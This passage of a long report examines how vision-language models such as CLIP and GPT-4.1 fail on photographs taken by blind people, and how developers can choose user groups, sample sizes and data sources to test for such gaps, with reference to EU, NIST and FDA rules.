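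The likely explanation is that the captions used to train CLIP seldom named such objects. Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three large training sets and found that ordinary objects were mentioned 16 to 17 times as often as disability objects, after adjusting for the different numbers of search terms. This ratio understates how rare canes are, because most of the mentions of disability objects were matches for glasses. In LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned images, the entry for glasses accounted for 17,620 of the 18,326 mentions, and its search terms included "glass", "frame" and "optical". Guide canes had 21 mentions and Braille readers had four. Without the glasses entry, the same calculation shows ordinary objects mentioned about 400 times as often as disability objects.

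The totals look too low. Cars and vehicles have only 22,867 mentions in those 400 million captions, so the researchers may have counted distinct phrases rather than every caption. The comparison between objects is probably more reliable than the totals.

Versions of CLIP trained on larger datasets were generally more accurate, but the accuracy gap between ordinary and disability objects stayed about the same. LAION-2B has seven times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M but fewer than four times as many distinct ones, which means much of the extra data repeats what was already there.

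Five example pictures of each object helped far more. Massiceti and colleagues averaged CLIP's embeddings of the five pictures and matched each new picture to the nearest average, without using the label. For objects filmed alone, accuracy on disability objects rose from 41.8% to 86.2%, and the gap shrank from 17.1 points to 2.1. For objects filmed among other things, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 54.5%, but the gap fell only from 25.1 points to 14.6. Using more pictures of each object, up to 40, brought no significant further gain.

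This suggests that CLIP could already distinguish a cane from other objects by its appearance and mostly lacked the connection to its name. Descriptions written by GPT-4 also support this explanation, since the better of two methods that used them cut the gap for objects filmed alone to 6.9 points without any example pictures. But both remedies left a gap of about 15 points in the cluttered videos, which look more like a user's kitchen table.

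The weakness carried over to systems built on CLIP. The image generator DALL-E 2 drew disability objects correctly in 18 of 80 pictures, compared with 74 of 80 for ordinary objects. When asked for a guide cane, it drew an ordinary walking stick.

### Words for touch and words for sight

Blind people often describe an object by how it feels, so Massiceti and colleagues also compared labels that name an object's material with labels that name its colour. Three annotators described each of 208 ORBIT objects by colour and by material, and CLIP matched pictures to labels such as "yellow mug" or "plastic cup". It was 7.1 points more accurate with the colour labels. The training captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials.

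Rarity in the captions may not be the only reason. Many household objects are plastic, so "plastic" may narrow down a list of objects less than "yellow" does, even for a person. The annotators also chose the adjectives from fixed lists, so the test only imitates how blind people might describe things. To measure the effect properly, a tester would need the words that blind users actually type or speak, and questions from sighted people about the same pictures.

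### How common each flaw is, and which ones defeat people

The flaw labels behind much of this research come from Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*. They showed each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs to five crowd workers, who either described the picture in a sentence or marked it as too poor to recognise, and then ticked any flaws they saw. A label counted if two of the five chose it.

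| Flaw | Share of all photographs | Share of these that people could not recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | about 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Obstructed view | 3.6% | just over 40% |

(The 19% and 26% were calculated from other percentages in the paper.) Overall, 14.8% of the photographs were unrecognisable. The most common flaws are therefore less likely to ruin a picture than some rarer ones. Rotation gives people little trouble because they can tilt their heads, and the crowd workers could also turn the picture on screen.

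Chiu and colleagues also tried five existing programs that score image quality. None could separate recognisable photographs from unrecognisable ones, because the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. One likely reason is that some of the programs had learned from synthetic corruptions, which may look different from the flaws a real camera produces. Another is that an ugly picture can still be recognisable.

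How much a flaw in a photograph lowers a model's accuracy depends a good deal on the task. In Massiceti and colleagues' regressions, blur lowered CLIP's accuracy by 11 points on ORBIT but by only one point on VizWiz-Classification. Poor lighting lowered it by 23 and 8 points respectively, an obstructed view by 9 and 14, and an awkward angle by 9 and 8.

On ORBIT, bad framing even appeared to help the models recognise objects. The people filming had been told to start close to the object and then move back, so the frames that cut off part of an object were also the close-ups, which are easier to recognise. The regression's estimate for bad framing therefore included the benefit of being close. Readers need to know how people took the pictures before they can conclude from such an estimate that a flaw is harmless.

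The regression also treats the errors in different frames as independent, but frames from the same video resemble each other. The 93,698 ORBIT frames come from at most 3,822 videos, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

### Four models on 1,859 product photographs

A blind shopper or cook may need to know a product's brand and flavour, which take much more detail to identify than a category such as "bottle". In their product test, Garg and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B, to name the brand and flavour.

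The researchers started with 23,431 VizWiz photographs and kept those that contained text and that at least three of five crowd workers had been able to caption. From these they selected pictures that at least four workers had called free of flaws, and pictures in which at least four had marked the same flaw. Four researchers then spent more than three months checking the pictures and recording each product's type, brand and variety. They dropped any picture whose product they could not agree on or identify with confidence. The final set has 729 clean photographs and 1,130 flawed ones.

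Each model captioned every photograph, and the researchers graded all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written them. A caption had to get the type, brand and variety right. This is stricter than common automatic measures, which compare wording and may score "Diet Coke" highly when the can is Coke Zero.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
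|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
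| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All with more than one flaw | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The clean photographs were also taken by blind people and showed the same kinds of groceries and household goods. GPT-4.1 got almost all of them right, so unfamiliar packaging was not the problem for these mostly American products. Most of its 24-point drop must come from the condition of the pictures.

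The clean and flawed photographs also differ in what they show. About 47% of the clean ones show a rounded label, such as the label on a can, compared with 29% of the flawed ones, and large panels of text are more common in the flawed ones. Neither feature affected GPT-4.1's performance much, so these differences are unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

The best model depends on the flaw. GPT-4.1 did better on badly framed pictures, while Gemini did slightly better on those with only blur and those with all three flaws. Gemini also led by nine points on pictures with both blur and rotation, but that is a difference of seven photographs. Molmo was unusually bad at rotation, which lowered its score by 52 points.

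The wrong answers were often specific and believable. GPT-4.1 identified a blurred can of Great Value kidney beans, but Gemini described it as Dole sliced strawberries, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chilli. When a box of Sprite Zero was partly out of frame, GPT-4.1 identified it as Dr Pepper and the other three as Pepsi. Small changes in aim could greatly affect the results. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways box of the cough medicine Mucinex with half the "M" cut off, but three recognised it in a similar photograph that included the whole letter.

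Models can also guess correctly from fragments. GPT-4.1 and Gemini both recognised a bag of Tide Pods although part of the name was missing, so a right answer does not prove that the model read the label. In *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026) found that open models could answer questions about blind people's photographs correctly and still fail to locate the part of the image that held the answer. They caution that the tool they used to mark out image regions may account for some of those failures.

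### An odds figure worked through

Garg and colleagues report that blur lowered GPT-4.1's odds of a right answer by 93.8%, but the model still identified 78.3% of the products in blurred photographs.

The constant in GPT-4.1's regression is 4.1068, so the predicted odds of a correct answer on a picture with none of the three flaws are e^4.1068, or about 61 to 1. That is 98.4% accuracy. The weight for blur is −2.7830, so blur multiplies the odds by e^−2.7830, or about 0.062. Blur alone therefore reduces the odds to about 3.8 to 1, or 79% accuracy, which is close to the accuracy observed.

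Poor framing alone lowered GPT-4.1's odds by about 92%, and rotation alone by about 87%. For Gemini, the reductions were 83% for blur, 85% for framing and 68% for rotation. In the same order, they were 84%, 80% and 59% for Llama, and 82%, 84% and 92% for Molmo.

Blur lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 20 points and Molmo's by 35. GPT-4.1's odds fell by a larger proportion because they started so high. Odds are useful for comparing flaws within one model, but a developer choosing between models should look at accuracy.

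The regressions also show that blur and bad framing together reduce accuracy less than their separate effects would predict. If the two flaws acted independently on the odds, GPT-4.1 would be right on only about 24% of the pictures that have both, but it was right on 71.1%. The regression accounts for the difference with an extra positive term of 2.0405 for these pictures, and the regressions for the other models have similar terms.

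Garg and colleagues suggest that once a picture is bad enough, further damage makes little difference. The way they chose the pictures may also contribute, because photographs with two severe flaws were more likely to be unreadable and therefore excluded, leaving pairs of milder flaws. Whatever the reason, a tester cannot use results on single flaws to predict accuracy on doubly flawed pictures, which made up 59% of the flawed set.

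### What the product test leaves out

The 74.9% is probably too high as an estimate for everything blind people photograph. Garg and colleagues kept only pictures that most crowd workers could caption, then lost about a third of the flawed product pictures while identifying the products. They also left out pictures with more than one product, along with books, clothing and banknotes. Nearly all the products came from English-speaking countries, and the models would probably do worse on products from elsewhere.

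The instructions, on the other hand, may have made the models look worse. They called for direct language, with no vague adjectives and no mention of blur or partly visible objects. That discouraged a model from explaining why it could not read a label, and a model that admitted it couldn't got no credit for doing so. GPT-4.1 described a blurred pot of Yoplait yogurt as an aluminium can, added that it could not identify the brand, and was marked wrong. Its failures on 25% of the flawed pictures therefore include incomplete and cautious captions as well as invented products, and the study does not give the proportions.

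The analysis also treats each flaw as present or absent, although slight blur may do no harm. Pictures that were too dark, too bright or obstructed were too few to analyse. *Focus Where It Counts* (2026) offers a little evidence on darkness. It tested a model that picks out the most important objects in a scene for people with low vision. The model scored 0.63 on 50 dark VizWiz photographs, against 0.79 on the full test set. On web photographs the score fell less, from 0.63 to 0.53, and the measured quality of the wording stayed the same, so a listener would have had little sign that the model was doing worse.

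The models in the product test date from 2024 and 2025, and Garg and colleagues ran the two open models in a compressed form to fit their hardware. Newer models would probably score higher. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a general test of visual skills, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31%, 64% and 46% on three groups of tasks, and its successor Gemini 3 Flash scored 63%, 75% and 78%. But those tasks do not use blind people's photographs, and nobody appears to have published results for a later model on the 1,859 product pictures, so the size of the drop for current models is unknown. A developer could measure it fairly easily because Garg and colleagues have released the dataset, although someone would have to grade the new captions by hand.

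### Photographs that nobody could read

Many of these photographs are too poor for anyone to interpret, so the fault is in the picture and not the model. In *CHALLENGES FOR BLIND AND VISION IMPAIRED USERS OF A VISUAL QUESTION ANSWERING*, Davis, Xie and Gurari (2019) examined 265 photographs of medicine packages that VizWiz users had sent. Only 46% were legible, and only 6% contained complete information.

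That is far worse than the 14.8% of VizWiz photographs overall that Chiu and colleagues reported as unrecognisable. The two studies used different pictures and different standards. A crowd worker can recognise a box of tablets and describe it in a sentence without being able to read the dose. Whether a photograph is good enough depends on what the person wants to know, so a single quality label cannot be right for every question.

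Testers can also avoid the problem by accident. *Assessing the ability of GPT-4o to visually recognize medications* reports a July 2024 test in which the researchers chose 20 medicines and photographed the packages themselves. A model's results on such pictures don't show how it would do on the illegible half of the photographs that Davis and colleagues examined.

People could still recognise the products in the flawed photographs. At most one of the five crowd workers who viewed each photograph had called it unrecognisable, and the researchers had identified the product in every one. The best model still failed on a quarter of them. Either better photographs or a model that could read what people can read would have prevented many of these errors.

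Rotation is the clearest case, because turning a picture sideways removes nothing from it. People found only 8.3% of rotated photographs unrecognisable, and some of those had other flaws. Molmo's accuracy fell from 86.8% on clean pictures to 34.5% on those whose only flaw was rotation.

In the product test, though, the researchers who set the human standard could read the crowd workers' captions, search the web for similar packaging, consult each other and discard the pictures that still puzzled them. A sighted person glancing at the same photographs would miss some products too. To learn how much of the 25% is due to the model, a tester could ask sighted people who had not seen the pictures to name the products without searching, and grade their answers by the same rules.

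## Choosing whom to test and how many inputs to collect

Garg and colleagues looked for failures in photographs taken by blind people and found that GPT-4.1 dropped from 98.5% on clean photographs to 74.9% on flawed ones. A developer who tests a random sample of all inputs would almost certainly miss such a drop. To find it before release, the developer has to choose whose inputs to collect and how many.

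### From the ways in to a list of groups

An assistant typically receives input through a camera, a microphone and a keyboard, and its answers also depend on earlier messages in a long conversation. For each kind of input, a tester can ask who produces it differently from the people whose inputs make up the existing tests. Blind people and people whose hands shake take different photographs. People who stammer pause where speech software may cut them off. People with dyslexia spell differently, and someone who confides in an assistant every night for months produces a conversation far longer than any in the usual test.

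People differ in many ways, so the list needs a filter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a useful one in its guidance on human factors, the study of how people use equipment. The FDA treats two groups of device users as distinct if their characteristics would probably affect how they interact with the device, or if they do different tasks with it. By that standard, the same person can belong to an unusual group for one type of input and an ordinary group for another. For example, a blind person's photographs look different from other people's, though their typed questions may look the same.

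The tester can then rank the groups by how unusual their inputs are, how grave an error would be and whether the person could notice it. For an assistant that accepts photographs, part of the list might look like this:

| Who sends the photographs | How unusual they are | A serious error | Would the person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people checking food and medicine | Often blurred, cut off or sideways | The wrong medicine | About half the time |
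| Travellers with allergies checking foreign ingredient lists | Sharp, but in a script the test lacks | A missed allergen | Rarely |
| Sighted people adding up crumpled receipts | Slightly | A wrong total | Usually |
| Family historians reading old handwriting | Very | A wrong name or date | Sometimes |

The ratings are guesses, except that participants in Hong and Kacorri's study caught about half of the recognition errors. The blind photographers and the travellers belong at the top because an error could injure them and they may well miss it. The travellers have good eyesight and take sharp pictures, so a tester who considered only disability or image quality would leave them out.

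### What a random sample contains

Suppose that 0.5% of an assistant's inputs are flawed photographs taken by blind people. Suppose also that its accuracy is 74.9% on those and 98.5% on everything else. Its overall accuracy is

0.995 × 98.5% + 0.005 × 74.9% = 98.38%

The failures lower the average by only 0.12 percentage points. In a test of 2,000 inputs, chance alone moves the score by up to about 0.55 points in either direction, so the drop would be undetectable.

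Reporting the group's score separately does not help if the inputs are sampled at random. A random sample of 2,000 inputs would contain about ten of these photographs, usually between four and seventeen. If the assistant got seven of ten right, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

### How many inputs the group needs

The standard formula for the number of inputs is

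n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected accuracy, d is the margin of error the tester will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With p = 0.75 and d = 0.03, n is about 800. Since only one input in 200 comes from the group, a tester would need to draw about 160,000 inputs at random to get those 800. Collecting directly from the group is the better plan, although finding the people takes work, which the next section describes.

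A smaller margin requires many more inputs. Estimating accuracy to within ten points takes 72 inputs, to within five points takes 288, and to within one point takes about 7,200. A tester who doesn't know what accuracy to expect can use p = 0.5, which gives the largest sample size, 1,067 inputs for a three-point margin.

Comparing two versions of a model takes more photographs. If each version gets its own 800, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.2 percentage points, so the test could easily miss an improvement from 75% to 78%. Giving both versions the same photographs usually narrows the margin, because the same pictures tend to be hard for both.

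If a tester collects extra inputs from one group, pooling them with the rest distorts the overall figure. Adding 800 of these photographs to the random 2,000 and averaging everything would give about 91.7%, which doesn't describe any real population of users. The overall figure should weight each group's result by its true share of the inputs, as in the weighted sum at the start.

### Many photographs from few people

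The formula assumes that the inputs are independent, but photographs from the same person are not. Someone who holds the phone too close will probably do it every time, and someone with a dark kitchen will send a series of dark pictures. Twenty photographs from one person therefore carry less information about blind people in general than one photograph from each of twenty people.

Statisticians measure this with the within-person correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a failure on one of a person's photographs gives no information about the next, and 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails for the same person. At an accuracy of 75% and a correlation of 0.1, a failure on one photograph raises the chance of failure on that person's next from 25% to 32.5%. That sounds minor, but it adds up. If each person sends m photographs, the number needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

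design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person contributes 20 photographs and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The tester then needs 2,320 photographs from 116 people to get the same precision as 800 independent photographs.

| Photographs per person | Design effect | Photographs needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 800 | 800 |
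| 5 | 1.4 | 1,120 | 224 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 2,320 | 116 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 4,720 | 95 |

Collecting five photographs from each person instead of one greatly reduces the number of people to recruit and requires 320 more photographs in total. Increasing from 20 to 50 per person doubles the total number of photographs but reduces the number of people by only 21. The study needs at least 800 × ρ people, which is 80 here, however many photographs each of them sends.

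ORBIT falls short of that minimum. Its 3,822 phone videos come from 67 people, an average of 57 each. If the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 6.6, and the videos carry about as much information as 580 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent falls to about 215. The real correlation could be higher or lower, and uneven contributions would reduce these estimates further.

According to *ORBIT* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, one of the dataset's two aims was to support recognisers that a blind person teaches to identify their own things. Those recognisers need several videos of the same object from the same person, so the repetition is not a design flaw. It becomes a problem when someone uses the videos to estimate accuracy for blind people in general. Karamolegkou and colleagues' video test used 1,069 ORBIT clips from 51 participants, about 21 each. If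 the correlation between results on clips from the same person is 0.1, those clips give about as much information as 360 independent ones.

Published margins of error often don't account for repeated inputs from the same people and objects. Massiceti and colleagues report CLIP's accuracy on ORBIT objects with a margin of 0.1 percentage points. That is roughly the margin you get by treating all 687,500 predictions, from 25 models on 27,500 frames, as independent. But the frames of disability objects show only 55 different objects. The large gap in accuracy between disability objects and ordinary ones is probably real, but the margin doesn't measure how much the result would change with another group of 67 people.

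The 8,900 images in VizWiz-Classification come from a pool of photographs taken by more than 11,000 users, so most contributors probably took very few of them. This makes the dataset more useful for estimating average accuracy among blind users than a larger number of videos from 67 people.

A small trial is enough for a rough check on the correlation. With 20 photographs per person and an average accuracy of 75%, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 10 points if the photographs were independent, and about 16 points if the correlation were 0.1. When calculating the final margin of error, the tester should resample whole people rather than single photographs, so that the margin reflects how much people differ.

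Besides narrowing margins of error, recruiting more people captures more of the variety among blind users. Massiceti, Anjum and Gurari report that three blind advocates on a panel at the 2022 VizWiz workshop all stressed that one blind person cannot speak for all. Someone who has been blind from birth, someone who lost their sight last year and someone with a little central vision may photograph the same tin in different ways. A test with 116 people will include more of these differences than a test with ten, even if the ten send more pictures.

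### When a test finds no failures

Some errors are rare but serious, such as confidently naming the wrong medicine. If a developer checks 300 photographs for this error and finds no cases, the true rate may still be above zero. A simple rule gives an upper limit for that rate.

If the model fails at rate p and the inputs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 300 photographs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. If users send a million such photographs a month, that bound still allows up to 10,000 misidentified medicines a month. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 photographs without a failure.

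A random sample of ten photographs from a group is too small to estimate reliably how often the model fails for that group. Even if the model got all ten right, it could still be failing on a quarter of the group's pictures.

The limit is also higher when several photographs come from the same person. If the 300 photographs came from 15 people, with a correlation of 0.1 between photographs by the same person, they provide as much information as about 103 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3%. If the failure depends mostly on the person, for example on an unusual way of holding the phone, the sample size is effectively 15 and the limit is about 18%. Testing 300 clean photographs gives no limit on the failure rate for blurred ones.

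### By numbers, by harm or by the worst-served group

A developer who can run only one full-size collection has to choose which group to collect from. The choice depends on what the test is for, and reasonable people disagree about that. Suppose the developer has made these guesses about the four groups. The harm from an error the person does not notice is in arbitrary units, and noticed errors count as zero harm.

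| Group | Inputs per 100,000 | Error rate | Share of errors unnoticed | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 10,000 | 6% | 20% | 1 | 120 |
| Travellers with allergies | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 10 | 450 |
| Blind photographers | 500 | 25% | 50% | 10 | 625 |
| Family historians | 200 | 60% | 50% | 1 | 60 |

A developer who weights groups by their number of inputs would study the receipts. One advantage of this approach is that every input counts the same, so nobody has to decide whose mistakes matter more. Receipts also account for more of the errors, with 600 in every 100,000 inputs against 125 for blind photographers. Raising accuracy on receipts by one percentage point would prevent as many errors as raising it by 20 points for blind photographers.

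Weighting by expected harm puts the blind photographers first. A wrong receipt total that the user corrects in a few seconds does less harm than swallowing the wrong tablet, so a method that counts the two errors equally will direct effort to the wrong place. But the calculation depends on guesses, including guesses about the error rates that the test is supposed to find. If the travellers' error rate were 8% and not 5%, their total would be 720 and they would come first. The comparison with receipts depends less on these guesses, because the blind photographers stay ahead as long as an unnoticed error harms a blind person at least twice as much as an error harms someone photographing a receipt.

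The remaining option is to put the worst-served group first. That group is usually identified by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group in the test, which here is 40% for the family historians. This rule needs no estimate of a group's size or of how much harm an error does, which a developer under pressure can skew in its own favour. It also protects small groups that other rules allow a developer to ignore. Putting the family historians first is odd, though, because misreading a surname from 1840 hurts nobody. A defender of the rule can reply that "worst served" should mean the greatest expected harm per input, which would put the blind photographers first, with 1.25 units per input against 0.45 for the travellers.

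Expected harm and the improved worst-group rule lead to different choices about whom to test when a group is very small. Suppose blind photographers sent 50 of every 100,000 inputs. Their total expected harm would drop to 62.5, well below the totals for the travellers and the receipts, so a developer who goes by total harm would test the travellers. The danger to each blind person would not change, so a developer who goes by the worst-served group would still test the blind photographers.

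Where an error can injure someone, the worst-served group has the stronger claim to at least one proper test. The wrong medicine is just as dangerous to someone in a small minority, and collecting and marking 800 photographs costs about the same whatever the group's share of the traffic. Total harm is a better guide for spending the rest of the budget, since the same money may prevent more injuries in a larger group.

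When a developer measures worst-group accuracy, the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low. If a system's true accuracy is 90% for each of ten groups and each group sends 30 inputs, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 81%. The developer can correct for this by testing the lowest-scoring group again on new inputs before drawing conclusions.

### Nobody can test every group

Detecting a large performance gap takes far fewer inputs than measuring one precisely, so testing many groups doesn't require a full collection for each. Developers often object that the list of groups is endless, and they are right that full collections for all of them would be impractical. Five yes-or-no traits already make 32 combinations, which at 800 inputs each would require 25,600 inputs.

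A tester can screen a group by collecting one photograph from each of 30 people and investigating further if the model fails on three or more. If the model's accuracy for the group is 75%, this check will miss the problem only about 1% of the time. If its accuracy is 98.5%, the check will raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. Screening ten groups takes 300 photographs, fewer than half the number needed for one full collection, and the tester can reserve full collections for the groups that fail the check.

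A check this small will often miss moderate gaps. A group with 90% accuracy would pass about 41% of the time. The check therefore suits a first look at many groups, but it is not enough for a group at the top of the list, where even a 10% error rate could injure people.

Different groups can also produce similar inputs. People with a tremor and blind people both send blurred photographs, so blurred photographs from one group offer partial evidence about the other. The evidence is limited because a person with a tremor can see that the label is out of frame and try again.

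Developers should at least record what they leave untested. NIST's *Measure*, part of a guide to its framework for managing AI risks, asks organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. The developer of a photo assistant could publish a list of the groups it considered but did not test, with the reason for each. Similarly, the FDA says that if device makers decide not to accommodate people with functional limitations who would otherwise be likely users, the label should explain what abilities a user needs.

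None of this helps a group that nobody thought of. Checks after release, which a later section covers, are the main protection there.

### What official rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 10*, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* and the FDA guidance are all relevant to choosing whom to include in a test. None would normally require a company to test a general-purpose photo assistant on blind people, because each is voluntary or applies to other products.

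| Text | Who it covers | Whom the test should represent | Number of people | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Depends on the system's intended purpose | None given | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | "The relevant population" | None given | Voluntary, under revision |
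| FDA human-factors guidance | Makers of medical devices | Each distinct group of users | At least 15 per group | Non-binding, revised in August 2026 |

The EU AI Act requires the data used to test a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people "in relation to whom" the maker intends the system to be used. That phrase clearly covers job applicants whom a system ranks, but less clearly covers everyone who sends a system a photograph. A more promising provision for blind users requires the data to take into account the behavioural and functional setting in which people will use the system. Taking pictures without seeing them is arguably part of such a setting.

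Under the Act, these requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, which the maker defines in its own instructions and sales material. A maker that never mentions blind users may therefore have a weaker duty to test on them than one that advertises to them. Makers must also identify gaps in their data that prevent compliance and how to fill them, but the article sets no minimum sample size or margin of error.

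These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly. The Omnibus did not change the requirement for representative data.

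The amendment also affects how developers can check results for disabled users. Information about a person's sight loss is health data, which EU privacy law restricts. A new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Developers of other AI systems may do the same under the same safeguards, but the article does not require them to look for bias.

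NIST's framework is more directly relevant. Measure 2.2, as reprinted by myctrl.tools, calls for evaluations involving human subjects to be "representative of the relevant population". But a developer could argue that running a model on stored photographs involves no human subjects, and the framework leaves the organisation to decide which population is relevant. According to a notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. Measure 2.2 uses none of those terms, so it could survive the revision, which is still in progress.

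Of the three, only FDA gives a number. Its 2016 guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users and lists sensory impairments among the characteristics to consider. People who use diabetes devices, for instance, may have eye damage from the disease, and FDA wants the test to include people with a representative range of such limitations. The manufacturer's employees should not normally take part.

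The current version of FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* dates from August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human-factors firm, it adds definitions, revises the section on documentation and removes an appendix on report structure. None of these changes concerns the number of participants. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA still expects representative users from each distinct population.

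The figure of 15 comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, who watched 60 people use one piece of software and then drew random subsets of them. Subsets of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Subsets of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%. FDA cautions that real users vary too much for any formula to give a correct sample size. It also stresses that the purpose of testing is to find problems and their causes, not to measure how often they occur.

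Fifteen people are enough for that purpose if the problem is common. They have a 96% chance of including someone affected by a problem that affects one user in five, but only a 54% chance if it affects one in twenty. They are too few to measure accuracy well. With 20 photographs from each person and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, the margin of error around a score of 75% would be about eight points. A developer who adopts FDA's number should use it to discover how a group's inputs go wrong, then collect inputs from many more people to estimate how often that happens.

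FDA does not ask every manufacturer to submit such a test. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a companion document of May 2026 sorts submissions into three categories, and only the highest calls for a full report with test results. The category depends partly on how complex the user interface is and how long people have used similar ones safely.

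This approach fits AI systems poorly when the model changes but the interface doesn't. In the transcript of FDA's July town hall, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), an official gives the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm and leaves the interface alone, a short summary of the human-factors evaluation is enough, though FDA may still want other evidence that the new algorithm works. But a new model in a photo assistant can change which users get correct answers, so a developer who followed this example would skip the test with blind users just when its old results stopped being reliable.

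## Collecting real inputs and judging the answers

After choosing a group and a sample size, a tester needs photographs. Blind people can supply them through ordinary use or take them at a researcher's request. Cheaper options are to have sighted people imitate blind users, damage clean pictures with software, or use a language model to simulate the user. Each source leaves something out, and the cheaper ones usually leave out more.

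| Source | Main cost | What it misses | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | Consent, privacy review, marking | Private papers, and people who do not share their data | Few prescriptions or bank letters in the test |
| Commissioned collection | Recruiting and paying people | The needs and hurry of daily life | Better scores than in real use |
| Sighted stand-ins | Modest pay | Mistakes that come from not seeing the picture | The object is nearly always in the frame |
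| Synthetic corruptions | Almost nothing | Bad framing, unfamiliar objects and settings | Large gains on the test, smaller ones on real photographs |
| Simulated users | Almost nothing | Differences between groups and between individuals | Different "people" give the same answers |

Someone then has to grade the model's answers. If the grading is too lenient, it can miss the errors the photographs were meant to reveal.

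### What real use leaves out

The VizWiz dataset comes from real use, but it contains only 43% of the questions that people sent. Some users had not agreed to share theirs, and Gurari and colleagues dropped 14,796 of the 48,169 that remained, for these reasons:

| Reason | Questions dropped |
|---|---|
| Fewer than two words in the question | 7,477 |
| Crowd workers saw identifying information | 4,626 |
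| Experts saw identifying information | 895 |
| Experts suspected it somewhere in a complex scene | 725 |
| Experts feared that enhancing a poor picture would reveal it | 578 |
| Experts saw clues to the person's location | 377 |
| Indecent content and other reasons | 118 |

That should leave 33,373 questions. The published dataset has 31,173, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Half of the dropped questions had no usable wording. Leaving them out makes sense in a question-answering test, but people send pictures with silent or clipped recordings, and an assistant has to respond to them.

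The pictures lost to privacy filtering matter more. Crowd workers flagged any picture that showed part of a face, a full name, an address or an account number. Two experts then removed what the crowd had missed, and their list of identifying information included prescriptions and financial statements. They had good reason to be cautious, because even a menu from a neighbourhood restaurant could help someone identify the photographer when combined with, for example, a local library's list of blind members.

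But the resulting test contains few documents for which a wrong answer could lose someone money or harm their health. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people before running their product test. Thirty-nine said they would mostly or almost always use AI alone to read a medication label, and 48 said the same of situations where personal privacy mattered most. The filter therefore removes some of the questions that people are least willing to ask another person.

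Removing photographs that show private information also skews what remains. One remaining question is "Who is this mail for?", which the crowd workers agreed was unanswerable. If the name had been legible, the rules would have required removing the photograph. For letters and similar papers, the dataset therefore tends to keep the photographs that nobody can read, which makes it nearly useless for testing how well a model reads an address.

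These limits come from publishing the pictures. A developer could ask users for permission to test on their private photographs, keep the pictures on a secure system and publish only the scores. The two-week diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues shows that this is practical on a small scale.

### Staged props and commissioned photographs

Gurari and colleagues suggested creating the missing private cases artificially. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (Tseng, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes such a collection, for which 26 blind and low-vision people photographed 16 kinds of fake private object, including pill bottles, prescriptions and bank statements. Each kind appears in the foreground of some pictures and in the background of others.

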